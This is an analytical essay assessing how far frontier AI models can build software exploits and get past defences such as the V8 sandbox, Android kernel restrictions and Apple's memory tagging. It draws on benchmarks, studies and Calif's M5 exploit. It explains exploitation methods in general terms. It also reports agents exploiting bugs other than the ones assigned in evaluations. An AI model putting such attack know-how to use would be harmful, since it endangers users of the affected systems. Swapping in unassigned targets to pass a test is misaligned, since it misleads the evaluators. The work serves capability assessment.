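With the defences turned on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. The other four models kept none of their 38 successes. The defences therefore removed a larger share of the weaker models' successes. Mythos Preview had about a third more successes than GPT-5.5 without the defences, and more than twice as many with them.

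The defences probably caused only part of the drop, because a model that solved a task once might fail a second attempt by chance. Wang and colleagues do not report a second round with the defences still off. Suppose Mythos Preview would have repeated two thirds of its 157 successes in such a round, or about 105. Its 45 successes against the defences would then be 43% of the expected number, rather than 29% of the original 157, which is still a large drop.

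With the defences switched off, GPT-5.4 exploited a bug in V8's compiler. The only sign of the bug was a crash in a special version of V8 for developers, and in the normal version it caused a harmless error. The model found a way to read slightly past the end of an object, extended this until it could read memory anywhere in the process, and then redirected the program to reveal the secret. It can't have remembered the bug, which was reported after its training data ended. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on, the same model failed because it could no longer work out reliable addresses and the sandboxes blocked the steps that had given it control.

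Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes but only 23% of those in ordinary programs. One possible reason is that a V8 exploit is itself a program, so the attacker can read memory, do calculations and adjust the next step. Many ordinary programs only take in a file, so the attacker can't easily react to what happens inside them. Another possible reason is that researchers had already published ways to escape the V8 sandbox.

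With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 in ExploitGym, but these results are not directly comparable. The model had three attempts and the patch in ExploitBench. In ExploitGym, it had one attempt with the defences on, and only on the 38 bugs it had already exploited without them. ExploitGym's V8 set also includes many bugs that automated testing had found, some of which may be impossible to exploit.

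More time helped Mythos Preview in ExploitGym too. With the limit raised to six hours and the defences off, it was still adding successes at the end, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Agents often used a different bug from the one they were given. Mythos Preview obtained 226 secrets in its two-hour runs, 69 of them this way, and GPT-5.5 obtained 210, including 90 this way. Wang and colleagues do not count these as successes. In many cases the agent noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one, and in a few it gave up on the assigned bug and searched the program for others.

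### Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits

Mythos Preview's success in the Firefox experiment looks much less general once the underlying bugs are known.

*Firefox 147*, a page of online notes on the model's system card, describes a test with 50 kinds of crash in Firefox's script engine and five attempts on each, 250 in total. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and its other layers of defence. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. This is almost certainly the same experiment that Carlini and colleagues reported, because those percentages equal exactly 181 and 2 attempts, which match their counts of working exploits.

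Nearly every successful run relied on the same two bugs, according to the *Section 3* page of the notes. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, though the model still achieved a lesser result in most attempts.

Picking the two most useful bugs out of 50 and exploiting them repeatedly both take skill, and Opus 4.6 nearly always failed. The first figure is a fair guide to danger, because an attacker needs only one good bug. But the second figure, which is low, is a better test of whether the model can exploit nearly any bug of a familiar kind.

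Cheng and colleagues tested a different skill with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. They used 12 contracts whose exploits became known after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each and took $35 million. Smart contracts have no address randomisation or memory sandbox, however, so the test did not measure whether the model can get past such defences.

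### Newer models

Later models have surpassed the May figures. OpenAI published these scores in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model. The last column gives scores on OpenAI's own newer version of ExploitBench.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | ExploitBench with bugs from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
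| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

On ExploitGym, even Opus 5 beat the 17% that Mythos Preview scored in May, though the companies may have used different time limits and settings. OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards that apply to customers. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses to write exploits.

The 100% score on ExploitBench combines the capabilities from five attempts per bug, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account of OpenAI's results by the security company Socket. It therefore can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's code execution on 18 of 41 bugs, which came from three attempts per bug. The score does suggest that the bugs Mythos Preview failed to exploit in May can be exploited.

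OpenAI also warned that Astra may have seen some of these bugs before. Socket reports that in one task, Astra couldn't exploit the bug it had been given and recalled a different known one. Models may be able to make the same kind of substitution on ExploitBench, because an old copy of V8 contains other bugs that have since become public. ExploitBench's checks show very reliably what an exploit can do, but it is less clear that they show which bug it used.

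OpenAI built the newer version because of these worries. It has 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5% on the older bugs.

Memory of the older bugs could explain some of that fall, but so could a difference in scoring. OpenAI describes the new results in terms of code execution, while the older score also gives credit for easier capabilities along the way, so a model that often gets only halfway would do better on the older measure. V8 may also have become harder to exploit. Scoring both sets of bugs the same way would show how much of the fall remains. Until then, the 39% is the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar V8 bug.

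Outside the benchmarks, accounts of Astra differ. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, the model used previously unknown bugs to run code in hardened browsers and gain higher privileges on hardened operating systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious bugs in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and the experts in OpenAI's tests may have helped the model in ways that Irregular did not.

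At least one newer model is still better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that, on the two benchmarks, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit. Like the longer runs of Mythos Preview, this suggests that much of the difference is in how well the models keep making progress on a hard exploit for hours.

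### Defences with published bypasses

The V8 sandbox was no longer a new defence when these models got past it, though doing so is still impressive. Google had switched it on by default by 2024, and researchers published several ways to escape it that same year. Wang and colleagues found agents using two of them. One appeared on a security company's blog in January 2024, and the other in a public code repository after players used it in hacking competitions. The agents had no general web access during the test, so they probably learned these methods in training.

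Lee and Brumley also told their models to ignore anything they thought they knew about a bug. The models read the patch and worked out how to exploit the bug, but they did so with general techniques from their training, much as a human researcher would. Fitting a published bypass to a particular bug is the second degree of transfer. Most models failed at this, which shows that it takes skill.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits went beyond published work. Earlier exploits for the same bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote the original exploit, and the two had rejected it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" with no public information on the technique. So the model can devise a method that experts had thought of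 but not published. But other people had already exploited this bug, and the model made an existing kind of attack more reliable.

Astra's results on the recent bugs may be more relevant to whether AI models can get past new defences. During that test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. If either was a flaw in the sandbox, Astra did more than apply a known bypass. Even then, it could have learned where the sandbox tends to fail from two years of public research.

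The V8 sandbox might have been a good test when it was new, but no model was capable enough then. Cheng and colleagues say that no model before Opus 4.6, which came out in 2026, made any progress in building primitives inside it. By then, several sandbox escapes were public.

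## Exploits where published techniques do not fit

Researchers can test whether a model depends on published bypasses even when no new defence is available. They can block the usual techniques on a familiar kind of program, or choose a platform that blocked them long ago.

### An interpreter under stacked defences

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Heelan blocked one route after another. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his own agents had found the bug, so no exploit for it existed. He set six tasks with different goals and defences, and the agents wrote over 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks and Opus 4.5 completed four.

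In the hardest task, the exploit had to write a line of text to a file. Heelan switched on address randomisation, control-flow integrity and a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses that reveals tampering. He added a sandbox that stopped the interpreter from starting other programs, and he removed every QuickJS function for using files or the operating system. GPT-5.2 found an indirect way to make the program run a series of existing functions that together wrote the file. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50.

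According to Heelan, the agents used known flaws in these defences and gaps in how people deploy them, the same ones that human exploit developers use. For example, he had applied control-flow integrity only to the interpreter, and the solution to the hardest task went through a system library. The agents did not break any of the defences in a new way. Their combinations of steps were new, but any working combination would have been, because nobody had exploited this bug before. Heelan had not seen the solution to the hardest task before and could not find it online, but he would not be surprised if professionals already knew it.

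Heelan published his prompts and tools, so other researchers can check the experiment themselves. For that reason, heise online's *AI and Security* contrasts it with reports whose claims readers must take on trust. Heelan warns that the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex than QuickJS.

Heelan expects exploit development to become a matter of spending, because an agent can search for a solution without human help and a program can check whether the solution works. As his tasks got harder, he kept finding solutions by paying for more attempts, and his budget ran out before the models stopped making progress. His argument is good where every defence has a gap that the search can reach, but weaker for a defence whose gaps nobody has found.

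### From a public Linux fix to an Android exploit

Android runs on the Linux kernel but denies ordinary apps many of the kernel functions that published Linux exploits use. Researchers have published Android exploits, so models have some familiarity with the platform, but much of the larger Linux literature does not apply to it. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether agents could turn public Linux fixes into Android exploits despite these restrictions.

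They started with every Linux kernel bug listed over 33 months in the CVE catalogue, a public record of vulnerabilities. They used simple rules and a language model to discard bugs that seemed irrelevant to Android or unlikely to affect memory. An agent then tried to trigger the rest.

| Stage | Bugs remaining |
|---|---|
| Listed from January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary app might reach | 1,233 |
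| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a version of Android | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Exploited | 17 |

Android's restrictions removed most of the 152 candidate bugs before the agents could try to exploit them. Permission rules blocked over 60% of the 114 bugs that dropped out at this stage, and roughly 20% needed kernel features that Android switches off.

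The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can pay to use. Each agent received the public fix, the kernel's source code and a virtual Android phone that it fully controlled for debugging. It had no web search, no ready-made input to trigger the bug and no advice on exploiting kernels. Once an agent had triggered the bug, Shehada and Qian asked it for an ordinary app that could gain root access (full administrator rights), turn off enforcement of Android's access rules and read a protected file. They stopped any attempt whose cost reached $1,250.

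A program checked each agent's claim of success by installing the app on a fresh virtual phone that the agent could not reach, with the production defences on. These defences included address randomisation, control-flow integrity and a hardware feature that stops the kernel from using an ordinary program's memory. A separate model then checked whether each exploit used the assigned bug, and all 17 did.

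A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321. Including failed attempts and screening, the 17 working exploits cost $28,770 in model use, or $1,692 each. Later work to make the exploits more reliable and move them to other targets cost extra. Shehada and Qian ran each exploit ten times on fresh virtual phones, and 15 of the 17 worked at least eight times.

Seventeen out of 38 is a much higher success rate than in ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 exploited eight of 193 Linux kernel bugs with the defences on, but the two tests differed in difficulty. The newer model had far longer than ExploitGym's two hours, and Shehada and Qian had already discarded the bugs that an app could not trigger. On the other hand, their agents had to work from a fix alone, which is harder than starting from an input that triggers the bug.

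Memory of published exploits explains at most some of the agents' 17 successes. Shehada and Qian found earlier public exploits for ten of the 38 bugs. The agents succeeded on seven of those ten and on ten of the other 28. The higher success rate on bugs with public exploits might come from memory, or from human researchers having picked the easier bugs.

An attacker would have plenty of time to use exploits like these. Fixes made in Linux took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, measured across eight pairs of a bug and a phone model. Google's Android security bulletins had listed only three of the 17 bugs. At every point in the periods studied, the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 each had at least one of the 17.

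### What it costs to change the target

Shehada and Qian also asked the agents to adapt each finished exploit to a newer kernel version from the same branch and to a version from a neighbouring branch. A branch is a line of kernel versions that developers maintain together. All 34 adaptations succeeded, at a median cost of $11.59 within a branch and $32.51 across branches. These costs are a rough measure of how much work a given change in the target creates.

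The difference between those two medians means very little. Both come from the same bug, whose two ports targeted an identical kernel but differed in cost from one run to the other. The totals are a better guide. Ports across branches cost $3,106 altogether, nearly three times as much as ports within a branch, and five of the 17 accounted for more than four fifths of that sum.

Three of the ports needed no change to the exploit's code and cost less than $2 each. In many others, the new kernel had mainly moved things around in memory, and the agent updated some numbers for around $10. The most expensive port cost $838, more than twice the median for building an exploit from scratch. For that port, the neighbouring kernel lacked a feature the exploit relied on, so the agent had to redesign a large part of the exploit.

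Real phones differ from virtual ones in timing and in details of the manufacturer's software. Shehada and Qian chose nine exploits for tests on Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded. Both failures involved the same bug on the Pixel 9, where the agent could not overcome differences in timing. The agent did get that exploit working on the Pixel 10.

So an agent that has one working exploit can usually adapt it to similar systems for much less than the first one cost, and can sometimes replace a missing part. But none of these ports was to a kernel with a major defence that the original lacked, so their costs can't be used to predict the price of getting past a new defence.

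### Why the agents failed

Of the 21 failed attempts, 16 ran out of money. In the other five, the agent stopped because it saw no way to gain root. In one of these, the bug could only overwrite unused padding.

Timing caused many of the failures. A race condition is a bug that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way, and the window for triggering it can last less than a millionth of a second. While building an exploit, an agent could use its control of the virtual phone to pause the kernel at the right moment or look up a secret address, neither of which an ordinary app can do. In most of the runs that ran out of money, the agent had built some primitives using this control and then could not make the exploit work without it.

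Three of the failures were on bugs that people had already exploited, so a solution existed. One agent could win the race while pausing part of the kernel, but its app either missed the timing window or crashed the phone. Another agent's program gained root from a command line but stopped working as an app, because the change altered the layout of memory. In the third case, the app gained root but damaged the kernel so much that it could not read the protected file.

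Shehada and Qian think that the model may not know enough techniques for winning races, but that a second run might have gone differently. They also suspect that expert knowledge would have steered the agents away from dead ends and saved money. Testing this would have given direct evidence of what people add, but they did not do so. Some attempts might also have succeeded with more money alone, since two agents had already gained root on their own test phones when they reached the limit.

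### Five methods judged to be new

Shehada and Qian compared the code of all 17 exploits with published work and found that the agents mostly drew on established methods for attacking Android. Many exploits ended with a data-only attack, which changed the kernel's record of what the app was allowed to do.

They judged two strategies and three techniques to be new. They use "strategy" to mean the overall route to control, and "technique" to mean a way of carrying out one part of it.

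- One strategy weakens a protection early and then uses information that the protection had been hiding. Attackers normally look for this information first. Five of the exploits took this route.
- The other strategy changes the outcome of a permission check by substituting a function that control-flow integrity also accepts.
- Two of the techniques keep the attacker's data in place in kernel memory for as long as the exploit needs it.
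- The last technique uses a small delay to tell whether the exploit has won a race, because Android hides the kernel's own messages from apps.

One technique for keeping data in place is the clearest example of what an agent can do when a published method does not fit. Linux exploits have standard ways of delaying the kernel to do this, but ordinary Android apps can't use them. The agent found a substitute among the functions that apps can still call. Another agent, working on a different bug, found a cleaner method that would also have suited this exploit, but the agents worked separately and could not share it.

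The new methods did not all produce reliable exploits. The exploit that substituted a function in the permission check worked in all ten trials on the virtual phone, but the one that relied on the delay worked in only one. People had already published exploits for both bugs, but Shehada and Qian could not find the agents' methods in earlier work, which suggests that the agents were not just repeating those exploits.

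### OpenAI's ten Linux techniques

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a much larger project on ordinary Linux, in which an automated system found 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user gain root. In January, Heelan had asked AI companies to report how much they had spent on attacking targets such as the Linux kernel and how many exploits they got. OpenAI did this for Linux.

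Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents selected about 7% of the kernel's code and listed 2,308 possible bugs in it. Other agents triggered 1,724 of these and tried to exploit the most promising ones on machines with normal desktop protections switched on. The cost was about $1,280 per exploited vulnerability. In an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of 200 exploits had reached root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was given, so OpenAI added an independent check.

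OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten techniques they had never seen. They showed the techniques to outside experts in kernel exploitation, who did not know them either. OpenAI withheld the technical details for safety reasons. Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, adds that five of the ten are data-only and one uses type confusion.

It is unclear which model came up with the ten techniques. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model behind the 948 exploits as GPT-6 Cyber. But Enter.co reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced exactly 166 Linux exploits in July, for $513,690. If OpenAI took its sample from that run, the techniques came from the same model that Shehada and Qian used. In either case, they are not evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

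TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes the report as also reading like marketing for OpenAI's next model. Outsiders can check some of the report's claims as Linux developers deal with the bugs. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, the developers had fixed 61 of the 948 bugs and were discussing another 299 in public. The claim about new techniques rests on statements from OpenAI and the experts it consulted.

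### How to judge whether a technique is new

Nobody can prove that a technique is new. Researchers can only report that they looked for earlier examples and found none, so the strength of the claim depends on where they looked and whom they asked.

| Source | What they called new | How they judged it | Technical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan | The solution to the hardest QuickJS task | His own knowledge and an online search | Published |
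| Shehada and Qian | Two strategies and three techniques | Comparison with published exploits | Published |
| OpenAI | Ten techniques | Its own researchers and outside experts | Withheld |

Asking experts covers unwritten knowledge that a comparison with published work misses. Professional exploit developers have good reasons to keep their best methods private, which is why Heelan was so cautious about his own case. But a model learns mainly from what people have written, so the published record is a better guide to whether it could have learned a technique from somebody else. A model may therefore have had to work out for itself a method that experts have used privately for years.

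Publishing the details makes either kind of judgement stronger, because a reader who recognises a technique can point to the earlier example and correct the record. Readers can do this for the Android techniques but not for OpenAI's ten, whose details are unpublished.

How much of an exploit is new also matters. A new exploit may consist entirely of known techniques, as Heelan's mostly did. A new technique may do a familiar job in a different way. A new bypass exposes a weakness in a defence, which other attackers can then use to exploit many bugs. All three can fairly be called novel, but only a new bypass is direct evidence that a model can get past a defence nobody has beaten.

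### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's strongest official statement about a model's ability to attack systems is its decision on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In August, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out that level. The company's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires.

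A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra had met, but it described the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which resembles the first condition.

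The evidence comes from Astra's results on the V8 benchmarks and from assessments led by experts. In one assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser that escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In another, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user to root.

These are serious results, but OpenAI released too little to show how they were obtained. It did not name the browser or the operating system, list the defences, describe the methods or explain what the experts contributed. The threshold requires success without human intervention, while OpenAI describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step". Someone could choose the target and suggest a direction without guiding each step, and that may be the kind of help Calif had in mind.

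Few outsiders can repeat the tests because, at launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Irregular evaluated Astra independently and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Neither condition mentions new defences. A model could reach the Critical level by finding new bugs in a hardened system and skilfully applying published bypasses, even if the system has many protections, as long as each has a published bypass. The designation is a reason to expect that Astra can do a great deal of damage, but it does not show that Astra has found a way past a defence with no public bypass.

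### From a new technique to a new defence

The Android results are still some evidence that models could get past a new defence. When a usual method was unavailable, the agents read the kernel's code, worked out what the system still allowed and tested their ideas until something worked. An agent could study a new defence the same way if it had the code and a machine to test on.

But the agents were filling gaps in attacks whose general plan was already well known. Both strategies needed a way around address randomisation, and the one that weakened a protection early depended on a method that researchers had already published for Pixel phones. The one that changed the permission check did not defeat control-flow integrity, which accepts any function of the right form. The agent found a useful function that qualified.

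All five methods also depend on the kernel allowing a bad memory access. They help an attacker prepare for that access, know when to make it, or use the result to take control of the phone. Memory tagging, the main protection on the Mac that Calif attacked, tries to stop the access. If it succeeds, an agent would have nothing to apply these methods to.

OpenAI's data-only techniques may be closer to what such an attack needs, since Calif's exploit was also data-only. But an attacker would still need a way to change the data. Without the technical details, outside researchers can't tell whether any of the five would help an attacker who had to deal with memory tagging first.

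## Apple's memory tagging defence and the exploit of May 2026

Memory tagging on the Mac that Calif attacked is part of Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which also includes hardened memory allocators and measures to keep the tags secret. Apple announced MIE in September 2025 in a post titled *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which describes half a decade of joint work on chips and operating systems. MIE first appeared in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, which use the A19 chips. Apple also built it into the M5, the chip in its latest MacBooks when Calif began its attack. Apple's platform security guide lists the A19 and M5 in the same column of its table of chip protections.

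Apple designed MIE mainly to stop mercenary spyware, which state actors have used against small numbers of targeted people. Its exploit chains cost millions of dollars. According to Apple, the known chains against iPhones, Windows and Android all use memory corruption. Apple wanted MIE to make these chains far more expensive to build and maintain, but did not claim it would stop every attack.

### How MIE works

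When a program needs memory for a new object, an allocator determines where to put it. Attackers try to influence the placement. To exploit a use-after-free, for example, an attacker tries to fill the freed block with an object of a different type. The program then reads the new object's data as if it belonged to the old one.

Apple's allocators make this harder by grouping objects by type and keeping the groups on separate pages of memory. If the photo viewer freed a record full of pointers, an attacker could no longer put a caption in its place. Apple has used such an allocator in the iPhone's kernel since iOS 15 and in other programs since iOS 17, so older iPhones also have this protection.

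A 16-kilobyte page of iPhone memory can hold many small objects. The allocators can keep different groups of objects apart, but they can't protect small objects in the same group from one another, so Apple uses memory tagging to do this. As Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* explains, each 16-byte slice of memory has a four-bit tag. The allocator chooses a tag for each object and puts the same tag in the pointer it gives to the program. The processor compares the two tags on each access.

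Neighbouring objects always get different tags. If the viewer writes past the end of a caption into the next object, the processor finds a mismatch and stops the write. The allocator also changes the tag when it reuses a freed block, so an old pointer to that block no longer matches.

The chip designer Arm published the original specification for memory tagging in 2019 to help developers find bugs. It offered an asynchronous mode, in which the processor reports a mismatch slightly late, giving an attacker a moment to use the corrupted memory. Apple uses only the synchronous mode, which stops the program at the bad access.

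The original design also left some memory, such as a program's global variables, untagged and unchecked, so an attacker with an overflow could target that memory instead. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, released in 2022, that makes this much harder. An attacker who starts from tagged memory now has to know that memory's tag to reach untagged memory.

The defence depends on attackers not knowing the tags. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the work, but the discarded work can still affect how long later operations take. An attacker who measures those delays can learn the tags without causing a crash. Researchers used this kind of attack to get past memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Apple says it designed its chips so that a tag's value never influences this early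 work. It also frequently changes the starting point of the random number generator that picks the tags.

The kernel's records of tags and allocations need protection too, since an attacker who could read or change them wouldn't have to guess the tags. MIE protects these records with a component called the Secure Page Table Monitor, which Apple says provides strong guarantees even after an attacker has compromised the kernel. An app also can't avoid the checks by asking the kernel to access memory on its behalf, because the kernel must follow the same tag rules as the app.

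### The odds of guessing a tag

Four bits allow 16 tags. If all are equally likely, a random guess is right one time in 16, or 6.25%. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, or the whole machine if it happens in the kernel.

An attacker who could keep trying, with a fresh tag each time, would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one correct guess in 11 attempts, and a 95% chance in 47. The failed attempts would be just a nuisance in a laboratory, where a researcher can keep restarting a test machine, but dozens of crashes on a victim's phone would leave log entries and might alert the owner. If an exploit required guessing two unrelated tags, the chance of getting both right the first time would be one in 256.

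For many attacks, the chance of passing the tag check is far from one in 16. A simple overflow into the next object always fails, because neighbours never share a tag, while an attacker who has learned the right tag always passes. A second bug that leaks a tagged pointer can therefore be more useful than any number of guesses, just as a leaked address is against address randomisation.

Longer tags would be harder to guess but would use more memory. A four-bit tag for every 16 bytes adds about 3% to memory use, which matches the figure in Tom's Hardware. An eight-bit tag would cut the chance of a correct guess to one in 256 but double the overhead.

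### What tagging leaves open

Some memory corruption never causes a mismatch. Suppose the photo viewer kept the caption and the pointer to the colour table in a single record. The whole record would have one tag, so an overlong caption could still overwrite the pointer. Apple acknowledges that overflows inside a single allocation can survive MIE. It calls such bugs extremely rare and expects even fewer to lead to a complete exploit.

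Apple's own offensive research team attacked MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones, but could not make any of them work, even by swapping in new bugs. It also tried more recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive MIE. A few kinds of memory corruption remained possible, but they were too unreliable for a successful exploit.

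Calif adds that, according to Apple's research, MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including two recently leaked exploit kits. This is good evidence that attacks designed for older iPhones stop working. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because Apple could test only the bugs and techniques it knew about.

Calif's exploit was a data-only attack, which explains only part of how it got past MIE. Since 2018, Apple's chips have had pointer authentication, which uses signatures to stop attackers from redirecting a program with a forged pointer. A data-only attack gets around that protection because it doesn't need a forged pointer.

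With memory tagging, the processor checks the tag on an object whether it holds a code pointer, a permission or a caption. Tagging therefore has to do the same thing against a data-only attack as against any other, which is to catch the bad access that first gives the attacker some control over memory.

### Six days in spring

Calif announced its exploit on 14 May 2026 (9to5Mac, 2026). Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined the firm on 27 April, and Josh Maine built the tools. They had a working exploit by 1 May, less than a week after Dang found the bugs.

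The exploit targets macOS 26.4.1 on real M5 hardware, with MIE protecting the kernel. It makes only normal requests to the operating system and combines two vulnerabilities with several techniques. Because it starts from an ordinary account, an attacker would first need a way to run a program on the Mac, perhaps by tricking its owner or using another exploit. Calif believes it was the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on hardware with MIE.

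The firm was already exploring how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging when it made the discovery, which it calls accidental. The six days from the first bug to the finished exploit don't include that earlier work.

Calif handed over a printed report at Apple's headquarters and kept the details secret until fixes were available in macOS 26.6. On 27 July, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026), in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, identified the two bugs as a type confusion (CVE-2026-64704) and a leak of uninitialised memory (CVE-2026-64699), in which the kernel provides a block of memory without first clearing its old contents.

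Some reports had already linked the exploit to a different bug, CVE-2026-28952, which Apple fixed in macOS 26.5, crediting Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. Private DevOps, for example, announced that a fix had shipped and cited this bug, although it warned that Apple's description differed from Calif's. ironPeak analysed the fix and explained that the MIE exploit used other bugs, which were still secret. The confusion could have misled Mac owners, because updating to 26.5 did not fix the bugs in Calif's exploit.

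In May, Calif said that Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they belonged to well-known classes. The July disclosure supports Calif's description of the bugs, since type confusion and leaks of uninitialised memory are both well-known classes.

The two classes also suggest how the attack could begin without triggering MIE. In a type confusion, a program can follow a valid pointer to an object and then treat the object as the wrong type. The tags match because a tag identifies a block of memory, not the type of data inside. The type-separated allocators don't help much either if the program's own logic picks the wrong type, since the attacker doesn't have to move any object. In the leak, the kernel reads a block that it is allowed to read but mistakenly passes on the block's old contents.

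An attacker would still have to turn these mistakes into the ability to read and write memory elsewhere in the kernel, where more tag checks and other defences apply. Blazakis and colleagues say the two bugs together make this possible, but they left the method out of the July post so that others could try to find it. They consider the pair "especially, though not uniquely, powerful" against Apple's kernel, so two kernel bugs chosen at random would probably not have been enough.

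### Who did what

Calif credits both the model and its own researchers, in fairly general terms.

| Task | What Calif says about Mythos Preview | What Calif says about its researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bugs | It helped identify them, and found them quickly because they belong to known classes | Dang found them on 25 April |
| Building the tools | Nothing specific | Maine built them |
| Developing the exploit | It assisted throughout | The team had a working exploit by 1 May |
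| Getting past MIE | Doing this autonomously "can be tricky" | "This is where human expertise comes in" |

Calif credits both Dang and the model with finding the bugs. Dang probably ran the search and the model spotted the mistakes, but Calif doesn't say who chose the code to search or who recognised that the two bugs would work well together. The phrase "assisted throughout" is even vaguer, since it could mean that the model answered questions about Apple's code or that it wrote most of the exploit.

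Blazakis had unusually relevant experience. On 28 April, Calif (2026) announced that he had just left Apple, which it called "the fruit company". Neither that announcement nor the account of the exploit explains what he had worked on there. If he had inside knowledge of the defences, his contribution would be hard for most security experts to match, and even harder for a model trained on public text.

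Thai Duong, Calif's chief executive, made a stronger claim to *The Wall Street Journal*, saying that the attack "couldn't have been pulled off by Mythos alone", as quoted by 9to5Mac. According to iClarified (2026), he thought the model excelled at reproducing documented techniques but had not yet shown that it could invent new ones. In Soha's Vietnamese report on the same interview, *Apple nghiên cứu hệ thống phòng thủ 'đỉnh cao' mất 5 năm*, he says that Calif had never seen the model come up with a new attack technique.

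Saying that a task is "tricky" for a model is a much weaker claim than saying the model "couldn't" do it, because the model might succeed with more time or more attempts, as Mythos Preview did with the V8 sandbox. To show that the model could not have managed alone, Calif would have needed to let it try. Neither the firm's account nor these reports of the interview describe such an attempt.

Duong's remark about new techniques is also best read as describing what Calif had seen by May. That same month, Anthropic's researchers described an unusually reliable V8 exploit that went beyond reproducing a documented attack, though it did not involve a new defence. GPT-5.6 Sol's Android techniques don't contradict him, because they came later and from another company's model.

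Calif knew of no public bypass of MIE, but a model or a person could have learned from two public sources. The attacks on Pixel phones had shown one way to defeat memory tagging, and Apple's announcement explained which attacks its engineers had worried about and named one kind of bug that could survive MIE.

How the work was divided between AI and people depends partly on what defeated MIE. The researchers may have found a weakness in the defence that would help attackers with many other bugs. If so, Calif is probably right to treat the bypass as a separate achievement and to credit people with much of it. Calif wrote in May that it was waiting for Apple to fix the vulnerabilities and the "attack path", which suggests that there was more to fix than two bugs.

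The other possibility is that these two bugs happened to do most of their damage in ways that MIE doesn't check. Calif also wrote that MIE "can be evaded" with the right vulnerabilities, and it expects AI systems to find more bugs of this kind. If choosing the right bugs was the hardest part of the bypass, and Mythos Preview helped find them, the model deserves more credit than Calif gave it in its explanation.

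### One success and no comparison

Calif wanted to see what was possible when it paired the best models with experts. The exploit is good evidence of that, because three researchers working with Mythos Preview succeeded within a week against a defence that no one had publicly beaten on a Mac. But it doesn't show how Mythos Preview would have done alone, or how long the same researchers would have taken without it.

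Calif has also published a success without saying how many earlier attempts failed, so its success rate against MIE could be high or very low. It reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July, but did not say how many of them it had tried to turn into MIE exploits.

The firm combines expert researchers with AI models, so it benefits from a story in which both were essential. Soha reports that the firm's website describes work with both Anthropic and OpenAI to find bugs and develop exploits. TechRadar lists it among the companies that received early access to Mythos Preview in April.

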